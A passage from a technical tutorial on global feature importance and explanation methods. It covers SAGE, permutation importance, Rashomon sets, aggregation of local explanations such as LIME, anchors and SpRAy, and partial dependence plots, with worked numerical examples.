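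If the product is a mistake and $Y = 2x_1$, the permutation importance of $x_2$ is 0, because the shuffled product is exactly as wrong as the original. Its SAGE value is −0.5, which shows that $x_2$ makes the model less accurate.

### SAGE as an average of local attributions

SAGE values are also averages of SHAP values, but of SHAP values computed on the loss. For one row $x$ with outcome $y$, the value of a subset is the loss that it saves on that row:

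$$v_{f,x,y}(S) = L(f_\varnothing, y) - L(f_S(x_S), y)$$

Dividing this among the features gives a local attribution, and its mean over all rows is the SAGE value. This follows from the linearity of the Shapley value, since the share of an average is the average of the shares. In the running model there are only two kinds of row:

| Rows | Outcome | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Loss saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
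| $x_2x_3$ equal to $x_1$ | ±3 | 6⅔ | 1⅙ | 1⅙ | 9 |
| $x_2x_3$ opposite to $x_1$ | ±1 | 1⅓ | −⅙ | −⅙ | 1 |
| Average | | 4 | ½ | ½ | 5 |

The attributions are averaged with their signs kept. This works because reductions in loss, unlike ordinary SHAP values, don't have to average out to zero. The attributions that exposed the swapped operating rooms also measured reductions in loss, but they were plotted by date instead of averaged.

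Computing accurate SHAP values for every row and then averaging them is wasteful, because noise in the individual rows would mostly cancel anyway. Covert and colleagues go straight to the average:

1. Draw a row with its outcome, and a random order of the features.
2. Start from the average prediction and compute its loss on that row.
3. Reveal the next feature. Fill in the features that are still unknown from $m$ background rows, average the $m$ predictions, and compute the loss of that average.
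4. Credit the feature with the fall in loss, and go on until every feature is known.
5. Repeat for $n$ rows and average each feature's credits.

The program stops when the largest standard error is a small fraction $t$, such as 0.01, of the spread between the highest and lowest scores:

$$\max_i \frac{\hat\sigma_i}{\sqrt n} < t\,\big(\max_i \hat\phi_i - \min_i \hat\phi_i\big)$$

For the running model the spread is 3.5, so sampling stops once every standard error is below 0.035. Halving the standard errors takes four times as many rows. The stopping rule doesn't detect the bias caused by using too few fill-ins, $m$. A small $m$ makes the averaged predictions noisy, which raises the loss. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) calculates this bias for an ideal model under squared error, when one feature is missing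 and its replacement values are drawn conditionally on the others. The score is too large by a factor of $1 + 1/m$, which is an excess of 1% for 100 fill-ins. With a single fill-in the score doubles, which explains the factor of two between shuffling and retraining.

Covert and colleagues tested SAGE in 2020 on five datasets: bank marketing, bicycle rentals, credit, breast cancer genes and images of handwritten digits. They drew thousands of random subsets of features, retrained a model on each, and correlated its performance with the total importance of the included features. SAGE's correlations ranged from 0.99 on the bank data to 0.49 on the digits. Permutation importance was never more than 0.003 behind and was slightly ahead on the credit data. Scoring each feature by removing it and retraining the model failed on the larger problems, with correlations of −0.04 on the genes and −0.45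 on the digits, where losing any one of 784 pixels hardly matters.

SAGE's advantage over averaging local explanations was much clearer, since reaching the same values through SHAP took 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations. In another test, the researchers shifted the month column of the bank data by one, as a coding error might, and the SAGE value of month dropped sharply.

### Duplicated and ignored features

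The methods differ more when features are correlated. The first two cases below use the two identical temperature columns again, with temperature as the outcome. One model averages the columns, and the other uses only the first. The third case is the sleeve-length model, which does not use weight even though weight has a correlation of 0.8 with height. In this case, the outcome equals the prediction. Conditional permutation is a variant of permutation importance that draws a feature's replacement values from that feature's distribution given all the other features.

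| | Copies, model averages them | Copies, model reads the first | Height, weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Conditional permutation | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.72, 0 |
| Leaving out and retraining | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.36, 0 |
| SAGE, marginal | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| SAGE, conditional | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.68, 0.32 |

If one of two identical columns is left out and the model is retrained, the other replaces it, so each gets a score of zero. Related columns should therefore also be left out as a group. Permutation importance understates the importance of copies too, but less severely. A single temperature column would score 2, but if the model averages $k$ copies of it, each scores only $2/k^2$.

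Only conditional SAGE gives weight any credit. Reyero Lobo and colleagues regard this as a fault. They propose a minimal axiom for importance measures, which says that a feature's importance is zero if and only if the feature is independent of the outcome given all the other features:

$$\psi(j) = 0 \iff X_j \perp Y \mid X_{-j}$$

They apply the axiom to the ideal predictor, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, and treat the fitted model as an estimate of it. Under standard assumptions about noise, permutation importance, its conditional version, retraining and marginal SAGE all meet the axiom, but conditional SAGE does not. They also assume that no feature is an exact function of the others. The second column of the table shows why this assumption is needed, since the first copy adds nothing to the second but has a permutation importance of 2.

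Whether an importance measure should meet the axiom depends on its use. For a scientist selecting variables, the 0.32 for weight is a false discovery. Covert and colleagues say that crediting unused features can be desirable, as it is for an auditor checking for forbidden features. Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept that importance is subjective, and offer the axiom as a minimum requirement for measures of unique predictive information.

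They also dispute the common view that permutation importance detects only a feature's plain association with the outcome, not what it adds to the other features. An ideal model ignores a feature that adds nothing, so shuffling that feature can't change the loss. This argument is sound for ideal models, but a fitted model may have learned to ignore such a feature only where there were data.

### Shuffled rows that could not exist

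Shuffling one of two correlated columns creates impossible rows, such as pregnant men, just as marginal filling-in does. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, trained random forests on 200 points where $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9 and only $x_1$ affected the outcome. The data lay along the diagonal of a square, but the shuffled points filled the whole square, including two corners with almost no training data. A tree predicts by averaging the training outcomes in the same region as the new point. In a nearly empty corner, that region extends to the data at one end of the diagonal or the other, depending on which feature the tree split on. Shuffling $x_2$ therefore changed the predictions there, so $x_2$ appeared important even though it had no effect on the outcome.

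In a larger simulation, Hooker and Mentch used ten features with known coefficients and again gave the first two a correlation of 0.9. With random forests and neural networks, those two ranked above three other features with the same coefficient of 1, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear regression kept the right order because the true relationship was linear, so the fitted model extrapolated correctly.

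Shuffling one feature can make a linear model with interaction terms far less accurate than guessing the average every time. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted such a model to the Boston housing data, where it explained 92% of the variance in house values in the test rows. The permutation importance of ZN, a zoning variable, was about 220, while guessing the average for every house would give a mean squared error of only about 84, the variance of the house values.

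Their remedy is a restricted shuffle. They convert each column to a normal distribution by rank, predict the feature from all the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, add these back to the predictions and convert the result to the original scale. This reduced the importance of ZN to 0.72. The new rows provably follow the distribution of the real ones if the dependence between the features has the form of a Gaussian copula, which may not be true of real data. A related method in the same work, which uses synthetic copies of the features called knockoffs, still gave ZN a score of 54, so which conditional method is used can matter as much as whether one is used at all.

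Conditional versions also change what the score means. In the ten-feature simulation, the true conditional importance of each correlated feature falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, below the 0.044 of a feature with half its coefficient. The low score correctly measures what the feature adds to its partner, but it understates how much the model uses the feature. For an ideal model and squared error, conditional permutation importance is exactly twice the retraining score, as for height in the table (0.72 and 0.36). Analysts can therefore estimate the same quantity by modelling the features or by retraining.

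Real data seldom show which ranking is right. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked high under permutation but low when they retrained the forest on the shuffled column. They warned that screening features by permutation might keep temperature instead of year. Reyero Lobo and colleagues used rental records from the same source and chose year as their example of an unimportant feature, because every method that meets their axiom gave it a score of zero.

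### Equally accurate models with different rankings

Because of the Rashomon effect, a feature's exact score in one model may be a poor guide to its importance in another equally accurate model. The models $ac_1 + (1-a)c_2$ all make the same predictions from the two temperature columns, but the permutation importance of the first column is $2a^2$, which rises from 0 to 2 as $a$ goes from 0 to 1.

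Fisher and colleagues therefore report a range. They fix a class of models $\mathcal F$ and a reference model, and collect every model in the class whose expected loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above the reference. They call this collection the Rashomon set, $\mathcal R(\varepsilon)$. Model class reliance is the lowest and highest model reliance in the set:

$$\Big[\min_{f \in \mathcal R(\varepsilon)} \mathrm{MR}(f),\ \max_{f \in \mathcal R(\varepsilon)} \mathrm{MR}(f)\Big]$$

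If the upper end of the range is low, no accurate model in the class depends much on the feature, and it can be dropped with little loss of accuracy. If the lower end is high, every accurate model depends on it. A wide range means that the ranking from any single model depends partly on which accurate model training happened to produce. The range also depends on which models the class includes. In the temperature example, the range has no upper limit if $a$ can be any number, and $a = 3$ already gives 18.

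Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary system that scores defendants in US courts for their risk of reoffending. They could not inspect the model, so they looked at how much reliance on these features varied among flexible models that predicted its scores well. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion assumes that at least one accurate model in their class relies on those features as much as COMPAS does. Even if that holds, COMPAS could still use them substantially.

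Finding the two ends requires a search over all good models, which Fisher and colleagues could do for linear and kernel models but not for neural networks. For small decision trees, later software lists the good models one by one. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares the feature ranking from the single best tree with the ranking from at least 10,000 near-optimal trees. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.71 on a diabetes dataset, 0.02 on a metal annealing dataset and −0.22 on a bank customer dataset. Using the best 100 trees instead of one raised $\tau$ for the bank data to 0.64, so a modest number of models can remove much of the effect of chance on the ranking. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) extends the idea to several kinds of model and plots one point per feature for each good model, which shows both where the models cluster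 and how far they spread.

### Intervals and tests

A confidence interval for a feature's importance can refer to one fitted model, to the models that a training procedure tends to produce, or to the best possible predictor. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package that supports all three. For a fixed model, the package compares losses row by row on a test set. For a training procedure, it splits the data into training and test rows about 15 times and refits the model each time. The splits share training rows, so treating them as independent gives intervals that are much too narrow. The Nadeau–Bengio correction widens the intervals, but their coverage is still imperfect.

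Burk and colleagues simulated 5,000 rows with $y = 2x_1 + x_3$ plus a little noise. Neither $x_2$, which has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$, nor $x_4$, which is independent of everything, affects the outcome. Three of the package's tests gave different verdicts on $x_2$:

- Permutation importance for boosted trees, with the corrected interval, gave $x_2$ a score of 0.001 against 1.62 for $x_1$. The tiny score was still significant, with a p-value of 0.004.
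- The conditional predictive impact test replaces a feature with a knockoff, which keeps its correlations with the other features but carries no extra information about the outcome. For a random forest, the p-value for $x_2$ was 0.11.
- Leaving out and retraining a forest gave a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ for $x_2$ and $2 \times 10^{-33}$ for the pure noise in $x_4$.

The last result probably arises because removing any column changes how a forest grows, and with enough test rows even a trivial difference between two models becomes significant. A small p-value there is evidence about the training procedure, not the outcome. Reyero Lobo and colleagues know of no fully valid test for permutation importance, because the usual approximation fails when the true importance is zero, and a plain t-test gives too many false positives when features are highly correlated. Burk and colleagues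 omit intervals for SAGE because nobody has established how often they contain the true value.

Testing many features also produces false positives by chance. The package can apply the Holm correction, which limits the chance of even one false positive and suits confirmatory studies. For exploration, it can instead apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the features declared important.

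## Summarising many local explanations with a few cases, groups or rules

A single ranking merges groups of inputs that the model treats differently. The running model, $f = 2x_1 + x_2x_3$, behaves like $2x_1 + x_2$ in the rows where $x_3 = +1$ and like $2x_1 - x_2$ in the others. These two formulas describe it completely, but nobody could work them out from the mean absolute SHAP values of 2, 0.5 and 0.5. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues) calls such averages "makeshift" because local methods were not designed to give a global view. The alternative is to keep several well-chosen local explanations.

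### Choosing which cases to read

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME and submodular pick (SP-LIME), a method for choosing which explanations a person should read if they have time for $B$ of them.

1. Explain every input with LIME, and write $W_{ij}$ for the absolute weight of feature $j$ in the explanation of input $i$.
2. Give each feature the importance $I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$.
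3. Start with an empty set $V$ and keep adding the input that raises the coverage $c(V)$ most, until $V$ has $B$ members.

The coverage is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one chosen explanation:

$$c(V) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\big[\exists\, i \in V : W_{ij} > 0\big]\, I_j$$

Suppose the inputs are five product reviews and the features are four words:

| | "broken" | "refund" | "great" | "gift" | Coverage alone | Gain after review 1 |
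|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | – |
| Review 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Review 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Review 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Review 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance $I_j$ | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | | |

The algorithm picks review 1 and then review 5, which together cover all four words. Reviews 2 and 3 add nothing once the reader has seen "broken". Finding the best set is NP-hard, but this greedy procedure always achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best coverage. This holds because the gain from adding an input never increases as the set grows, a property called submodularity.

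Coverage counts a word as shown no matter how small its weight is. Review 5 ranks above review 4 even though "great" has a weight of only 1 in review 5 and 3 in review 4. Coverage also ignores the sign of a weight, so a word that raises one prediction and lowers another counts as covered after one example. In the running model, every feature has a nonzero SHAP value in every row, so any single row gives full coverage and the second behaviour stays hidden. Submodular pick suits text, where each explanation lists a few words from a large vocabulary.

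Ribeiro and colleagues tested submodular pick by asking online workers, 100 for each method, to choose between two classifiers of posts about Christianity and atheism. One was 94.0% accurate on held-out posts but only 57.3% accurate on websites about the same subjects, because it relied on things like headers and authors' names. The other, trained without many of these features, was 88.6% accurate on the posts and 69.0% accurate on the websites. Each worker saw six documents, each with an explanation of up to six words. When the documents were chosen at random, about 75% of workers chose the better classifier, according to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), and submodular pick raised the share considerably.

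The procedure is slow because it has to explain every input before it can choose a few. In 2016, LIME took about ten minutes per image for a large network, so a thousand images would have taken about a week.

### Adding up scores that are not comparable

The importance score in submodular pick also ranks features globally. It is the square root of the sum of a feature's absolute weights, so it gives the same order as the mean absolute weight over all rows. On text, this favours common words. If "the" has a weight of 0.01 in each of 2,500 documents and "excellent" has a weight of 0.4 in each of 40, the sums are 25 and 16, so "the" ranks first.

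van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, compared this rule with two others. The average rule divides the sum by the number of documents in which the word has a nonzero weight:

$$I_j^{\text{avg}} = \frac{\sum_i W_{ij}}{|\{i : W_{ij} \neq 0\}|}$$

This puts "excellent" far above "the", but a name that occurs once with a weight of 0.5 beats both. The homogeneity rule instead keeps the original importance and multiplies it by a factor between 0 and 1:

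$$I_j^{H} = \Big(1 - \frac{H_j - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}\Big) I_j$$

Here $H_j$ is the entropy of the word's importance across the predicted classes. It is zero when all the importance falls in one class and largest when it is spread equally across the classes. A word that matters only for posts about hockey keeps its score, while "the" loses most of it.

To test the rules, van der Linden and colleagues deleted words from each document in the order of the global ranking and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. The better the ranking, the faster the probability falls. They tested one classifier on the sentiment of 3,000 sentences from review sites and another that sorted about 20,000 newsgroup posts into 20 classes. On both tasks, ranking words by their summed weights did only slightly better than deleting words at random. The average rule did best on sentiment.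 The homogeneity rule did best on the newsgroups, probably because a word can be decisive for one class and irrelevant to the other 19, which lowers its average.

None of the three rules solves the more basic problem that a LIME weight of 0.2 may not mean the same thing in two different documents. The weight depends on how many features share the explanation and on the size of the prediction.

Anchors, a local method from LIME's inventors, does not use weights of this kind. In the simplest version of the method, a word is an anchor for a prediction if keeping that word and randomly changing the rest of the document almost never changes the prediction. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) aggregated anchors over whole document collections in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*. For each class, they counted how often each word $w$ occurred as an anchor, $A^+(w)$, and how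 often it occurred without being one, $A^-(w)$. The earlier rules then become $\sqrt{A^+}$ and $A^+/(A^+ + A^-)$, and they have the same faults as before. For Amazon toy reviews that a classifier had labelled as genuine, the first rule's top ten words included "it", "the", "to" and "this", while the second rule gave "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths".

Mor and colleagues derived a new rule from a model in which anchors are partly noise. With their setting of half noise, it ranks words by

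$$2\,\frac{A^+(w)}{\sum_{w'} A^+(w')} - \frac{A^-(w)}{\sum_{w'} A^-(w')}$$

which is twice the word's share of all anchors minus its share of all non-anchors. The top words now included "disappointment", "broke" and "waste", although "not", "but" and "it" were still there. As a check, they added the sentence "It is just a small item" to reviews with the opposite label, and the classifier's accuracy dropped by 60%. With "usual" in place of "small", a word that was not on the list, it dropped by 8%.

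In Mor and colleagues' deletion test, the average rule came last, although it had performed best on sentiment in the earlier study. This may be partly because the tests deleted words differently. Van der Linden and colleagues deleted the same number of words from every document, so a rare word at the top of the ranking did little harm. Mor and colleagues deleted only the top 20 words of the whole collection, so if those words were rare, most documents stayed unchanged. Analysts should therefore choose a test based on whether they need a short list for people to read or a complete ranking.

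The public Anchors program took almost two days to process 10,000 documents. Better code reduced this to a little over an hour. Approximations, such as drawing fewer random changes per word, sped up the calculation by a further factor of up to 30, with little loss of quality.

### Clustering the attributions

Neither a ranking nor a list of covered features works for an image classifier, whose features are pixels. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, grouped whole attributions instead, with a method called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy:

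1. Compute a heatmap for each image of a class. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Connect each heatmap to its most similar neighbours and cluster the resulting graph.
4. Choose the number of clusters from the eigenvalues, and look at examples from each cluster.

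*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes the third step in detail. The similarity of heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is $s_{ij} = \exp(-\|h_i - h_j\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$ if they are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The program computes the eigenvalues of $I - D^{-1}S$, where $S$ is the matrix of similarities and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of its row sums. If the graph consisted of four unconnected groups, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero, so four eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump suggest four clusters.

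Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to an older type of classifier, based on Fisher vectors, that recognised horses about as well as the best systems of its time. The heatmaps of horse images formed four clusters. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one cluster, on hurdles and other surroundings in another, and on a copyright tag in the corner of the image in the other two. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset carried this tag. Cutting it out greatly weakened the prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Testing on images from the same dataset could not reveal the problem, because those images had the tag too. Such models are called Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people around it.

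The tag produced two clusters because it appears in different places in upright and wide pictures. The method groups heatmaps that look alike, so a person still has to decide which clusters represent the same strategy. The method also revealed that a neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding added at the edges to make the pictures square. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand.

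Later tests by Delzer and Bender, of whether the clusters could be used to label every image as having or lacking a misleading feature, were less encouraging. In most of their datasets, the rare combinations of class and misleading feature had only eight training images each. They got accurate labels when the feature was background brightness, but no usable labels when it was a person's gender in a task about hair colour. They gave up on four of the nine datasets, and in the worst remaining case only 20% of the labels for a rare group were right. A cluster analysis that finds nothing suspicious is therefore weak evidence that a model is sound.

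With tabular data, the result depends on what the analyst clusters. Clustering SHAP values groups rows with similar feature contributions, while clustering local slopes groups rows where the model responds similarly to changes in the features. In the running model, the SHAP values are $(2x_1,\ x_2x_3/2,\ x_2x_3/2)$. Dividing the rows into two clusters by these values separates $x_1 = +1$ from $x_1 = -1$, because the contribution of $x_1$ varies most, even though $x_1$ works the same way in every row. The local slopes are $(2, x_3, x_2)$, so clustering them ignores $x_1$, whose slope is constant, and separates the rows by the interaction.

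### Reducing hundreds of local models to a few

The linear model that LIME fits around one input can also make predictions for other inputs. Neighbouring inputs often have nearly interchangeable local models. *ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) uses this redundancy to select a few local models, called proxies, that together reproduce the original model's predictions.

Let $g_1, \dots, g_m$ be the local models and $\ell$ a loss that compares their predictions with those of $f$. For a set of proxies $S$, an error tolerance $\varepsilon$ and $n$ inputs, the coverage and the average loss are

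$$C(S) = \frac{1}{n}\Big|\Big\{j : \min_{i \in S} \ell(g_i(x_j), f(x_j)) \le \varepsilon\Big\}\Big|, \qquad \mathcal{L}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \min_{i \in S} \ell(g_i(x_j), f(x_j))$$

The analyst fixes the number of proxies, $k$, and can then maximise coverage, minimise loss, or maximise a mixture of the two:

$$U(S) = \lambda\, C(S) + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}} - \mathcal{L}(S)}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}}$$

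Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}$ is the loss of a simple starting model. All three versions use the same greedy algorithm as submodular pick, adding whichever local model improves the objective most. The 63% guarantee applies to coverage, the reduction in loss and the mixture.

In the running model, suppose a local method has produced the three formulas $2x_1$, $2x_1 + x_2$ and $2x_1 - x_2$. With squared error and a tolerance of 0.5, the sets compare as follows:

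| Proxies | Coverage | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2x_1$ | 0% | 1 |
| $2x_1 + x_2$ | 50% | 2 |
| $2x_1$ and $2x_1 + x_2$ | 50% | 0.5 |
| $2x_1 + x_2$ and $2x_1 - x_2$ | 100% | 0 |

If the analyst minimises loss with $k = 2$, the greedy algorithm picks $2x_1$ first and cannot drop it later, so it ends with a loss of 0.5 and misses the perfect pair. Maximising coverage finds that pair. The mixture also finds it with $\lambda = 0.5$ and a baseline loss of 5 (the loss from always predicting the average), because $2x_1 + x_2$ scores 0.55 at the first step and $2x_1$ scores 0.4.

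Seppäläinen and colleagues tested the method on six regression and six classification datasets, with about 2,000 to 266,000 rows each. The models included random forests, neural networks and boosted trees, and the local explanations came from several methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. For many combinations, five proxies matched or beat the full set of 500 local models on held-out inputs, and adding more proxies made little difference. Explaining a random sample of a few hundred inputs was enough. In one example, four proxies summarised a random forest that distinguished particle jets produced by quarks from those produced by gluons. Their coefficients agreed with the physical theory that wider jets are more likely to come from gluons.

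Five models can do better than the 500 they came from because the selection favours models that work for many inputs. A new input has no local model of its own, so the researchers gave it the model of the nearest training input, and a model fitted closely to one spot can be badly wrong a short distance away. Beating the full set is therefore not always difficult. On census data about income, a single linear model for everybody approximated the neural network more closely on held-out people than the full sets of local models did, although it was within the tolerance for only about 60% of the rows.

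The proxies also don't include a description of where each one applies. For the running model, the output would be two formulas and a list assigning rows to them, and the reader would have to work out that $x_3$ determines which formula applies. Rules include this information, as in "if age is at most 25 and income is at most 900, deny the loan". GLocalX (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) merges many local rules of this kind into a smaller global set, but it works only for classification. In the comparison by Seppäläinen and colleagues, it followed the models about as well as a reduced set of the same rules but took hundreds or thousands of seconds instead of a few.

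### Coverage, fidelity and stability

Coverage has several meanings in this literature. In submodular pick, it is the importance of the features shown, and in ExplainReduce, it is the share of inputs that some proxy predicts well. Li, Cummings and Mintz (2020), in *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction*, count the inputs within a fixed distance of a chosen local model's centre, whether or not that local model predicts them well. They measure accuracy separately as fidelity, the share of covered inputs where the explanation and the original model give the same answer. Their method maximises coverage while requiring every chosen local model to reach a minimum fidelity.

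Fidelity and coverage need to be reported together. On medical data with several classes, Li and colleagues reached 90% fidelity while covering 40% to 50% of the inputs, whereas existing global methods covered all inputs with 70% fidelity. Which is better depends on whether the user can accept having no explanation for half the patients. Seppäläinen and colleagues, however, use "fidelity" for a loss, so lower values are better in their results.

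Another weakness of ExplainReduce's coverage measure is that it uses the model's answer to choose the best proxy for each input. For a yes-or-no classifier, the two constant models "always yes" and "always no" would cover every input without explaining anything about the classifier. Fidelity on held-out inputs avoids this problem if the rule for assigning proxies doesn't use the model's answer, for example if it gives each input the proxy of its nearest training input.

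Analysts need to check separately whether a summary is stable. Seppäläinen and colleagues report an "instability" score, which is a local model's loss on the five nearest neighbours of its input. This measures whether similar inputs can share an explanation, but not whether another sample of data would have produced the same summary. To test that, analysts can draw new samples of rows with replacement, repeat the whole procedure on each, and compare the results on one fixed set of inputs. They can compare clusters by how often two inputs stay together, and chosen cases by whether the same features appear, since two different reviews can illustrate the same point.

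For proxies, the analyst should compare both the formulas and their predictions. The pair $2x_1 + x_3$ and $2x_1 - x_3$ and the pair with $x_2$ both describe the running model perfectly, so a small change in the sample could change which pair the summary uses. The predictions would be identical, but one reader would conclude that the effect of $x_2$ varies between groups and another that the effect of $x_3$ does.

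## Drawing and reading a partial dependence plot

An importance score shows the size of a feature's effect but not its direction or shape. For example, a mean absolute SHAP value of €12,000 for area could come from a predicted price that rises steadily with area or from one that levels off above 80 square metres. A partial dependence (PD) plot distinguishes the two cases by showing the average prediction at each of several values of the feature.

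Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, introduced the plot to interpret gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees, but it works for any model. For feature $j$ and a chosen value $z$, the definition is

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(z, X_{-j})\big]$$

where the other features $X_{-j}$ vary as they do in the whole population. This is marginal filling-in for every feature except $j$. The estimate from $n$ rows is

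$$\widehat{\mathrm{PD}}_j(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(z, x_{-j}^{(i)}\big)$$

### From the formula to the plot

1. Choose a grid of values for the feature, such as its deciles.
2. Set the feature to the first grid value in every row, and leave the other features as they are.
3. Run the model on the changed rows and average the predictions.
4. Do the same for the other grid values.
5. Plot the averages against the grid values, and mark along the axis where the data lie.

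*Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) repeats earlier advice to space the grid by quantiles instead of equal steps. Equal steps between the lowest and highest income in a country would put nearly every grid point at incomes that almost nobody has. The marks on the axis, which show where the data lie, also matter because data can be sparse in parts of the range. In the chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* of Molnar's textbook, predicted bicycle rentals stay level as the wind rises from 25 to 35 kilometres per hour. The training data contain few such windy days, so the model probably could not learn that people cycle less on them. For a categorical feature, the plot has one bar for each category.

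Suppose a model predicts an apartment's price, in thousands of euros, as 50 plus 4 for each square metre, or 5 for each square metre if there is a park nearby. With four apartments and three grid values, the calculation is:

| Apartment | Area (m²) | Park | Actual prediction | Area set to 30 | Area set to 50 | Area set to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | no | 170 | 170 | 250 | 450 |
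| B | 50 | yes | 300 | 200 | 300 | 550 |
| C | 60 | no | 290 | 170 | 250 | 450 |
| D | 100 | yes | 550 | 200 | 300 | 550 |
| Average | | | 327.5 | **185** | **275** | **500** |

The curve passes through 185, 275 and 500. It rises by €4,500 per square metre, which is the average of the two rates but not the rate for any of the four apartments.

A simpler plot would average the model's predictions for the apartments that actually have each area. Between 30 and 100 square metres, that curve rises by 380, compared with 315 for PD, because the largest apartment is also near a park. Friedman rejected this plot because it mixes the feature's own effect with the effects of everything correlated with it. In the sleeve-length model, which uses only height, the simpler curve for weight has a slope of 0.8, while the PD curve is flat. PD recovers $g$ up to a constant shift if the model is a sum, $f =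 g(x_j) + h(x_{-j})$, and up to a constant factor if it is a product, $f = g(x_j)\,h(x_{-j})$. The simpler curve generally doesn't recover $g$ in either case unless the features are independent.

Each grid value requires one prediction per row, so a curve with $G$ grid values and $n$ rows requires $G \times n$ model evaluations. The apartment curve needed 12. With 1,000 rows and 20 grid values, each feature needs 20,000, and a surface for two features on a 20-by-20 grid needs 400,000. Using a random sample of the rows reduces the number of evaluations.

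A faster method for decision trees does not use the rows. At a split on the plotted feature, the program follows the branch that matches the grid value. At any other split, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that took it. The height of the curve is the weighted average of the predictions at the ends of the branches. The two methods can disagree when features are correlated, because the shares at a split come only from the training rows that reached it. In scikit-learn, a popular Python library, the row-based method is named "brute" and the tree method "recursion" (see the user guide page *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*).

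### Flat curves

In the running model, $f = 2x_1 + x_2x_3$, the curve for $x_1$ runs from −2 to 2 because $x_2x_3$ averages to 0. The curve for $x_2$ is flat. Setting $x_2 = +1$ in every row gives $2x_1 + x_3$, setting $x_2 = -1$ gives $2x_1 - x_3$, and both average to 0. The curve for $x_3$ is flat for the same reason.

A model can therefore use a feature whose PD curve is flat. Changing $x_2$ from −1 to +1 raises the prediction by 2 in half the rows and lowers it by 2 in the other half. The permutation importance of $x_2$ is 2, and its mean absolute SHAP value is 0.5. Drawing a separate curve for each row (an ICE curve) shows the two opposite effects. Friedman's result for products has an exception for the same reason. If the model were just $x_2x_3$, the constant factor for $x_2$ would be the average of $x_3$, which is 0, so the curve would be flat.

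If two points on a partial dependence curve differ in height, changing the feature must have changed the model's output for at least one row, because every point averages over the same rows.

Some software turns PD curves into importance scores by taking the standard deviation of each curve's heights. This score is zero for $x_2$ and $x_3$. As Molnar points out in his chapter, it also gives equal weight to a feature value that occurs once and one that occurs a thousand times.

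To find out how much the curves could be leaving out, one can fit a second model that cannot represent interactions and compare the two models' accuracy. Friedman did this with boosted trees, since trees with only one split each add up to a model without interactions. He predicted income from the other answers in 9,409 questionnaires that shoppers had filled in around San Francisco. The one-split trees had 60% of the error of a constant prediction, and much larger trees had 59%, so interactions hardly mattered and the curves for the one-split model described it completely. For the titanium content of 13,317 garnets, one version of the algorithm had 57% of the constant prediction's error with one-split trees and 43% with large ones. A PD surface for gallium and zirconium then showed that the prediction barely depended on either element when the other was at its lowest, which separate curves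 could not have shown.

### Partial dependence and SHAP values

PD is the SHAP value function for a single feature. With marginal filling-in, the expected prediction for someone who knows only feature $j$ is

$$v(\{j\}) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_j, X_{-j})\big] = \mathrm{PD}_j(x_j)$$

If feature $j$ is the first one revealed, its contribution is the height of its PD curve above the average prediction. If other features come first, the contribution may be different. In a purely additive model it is always the same, so the SHAP values trace the PD curve, centred to have an average of zero:

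$$\phi_j(x) = \mathrm{PD}_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

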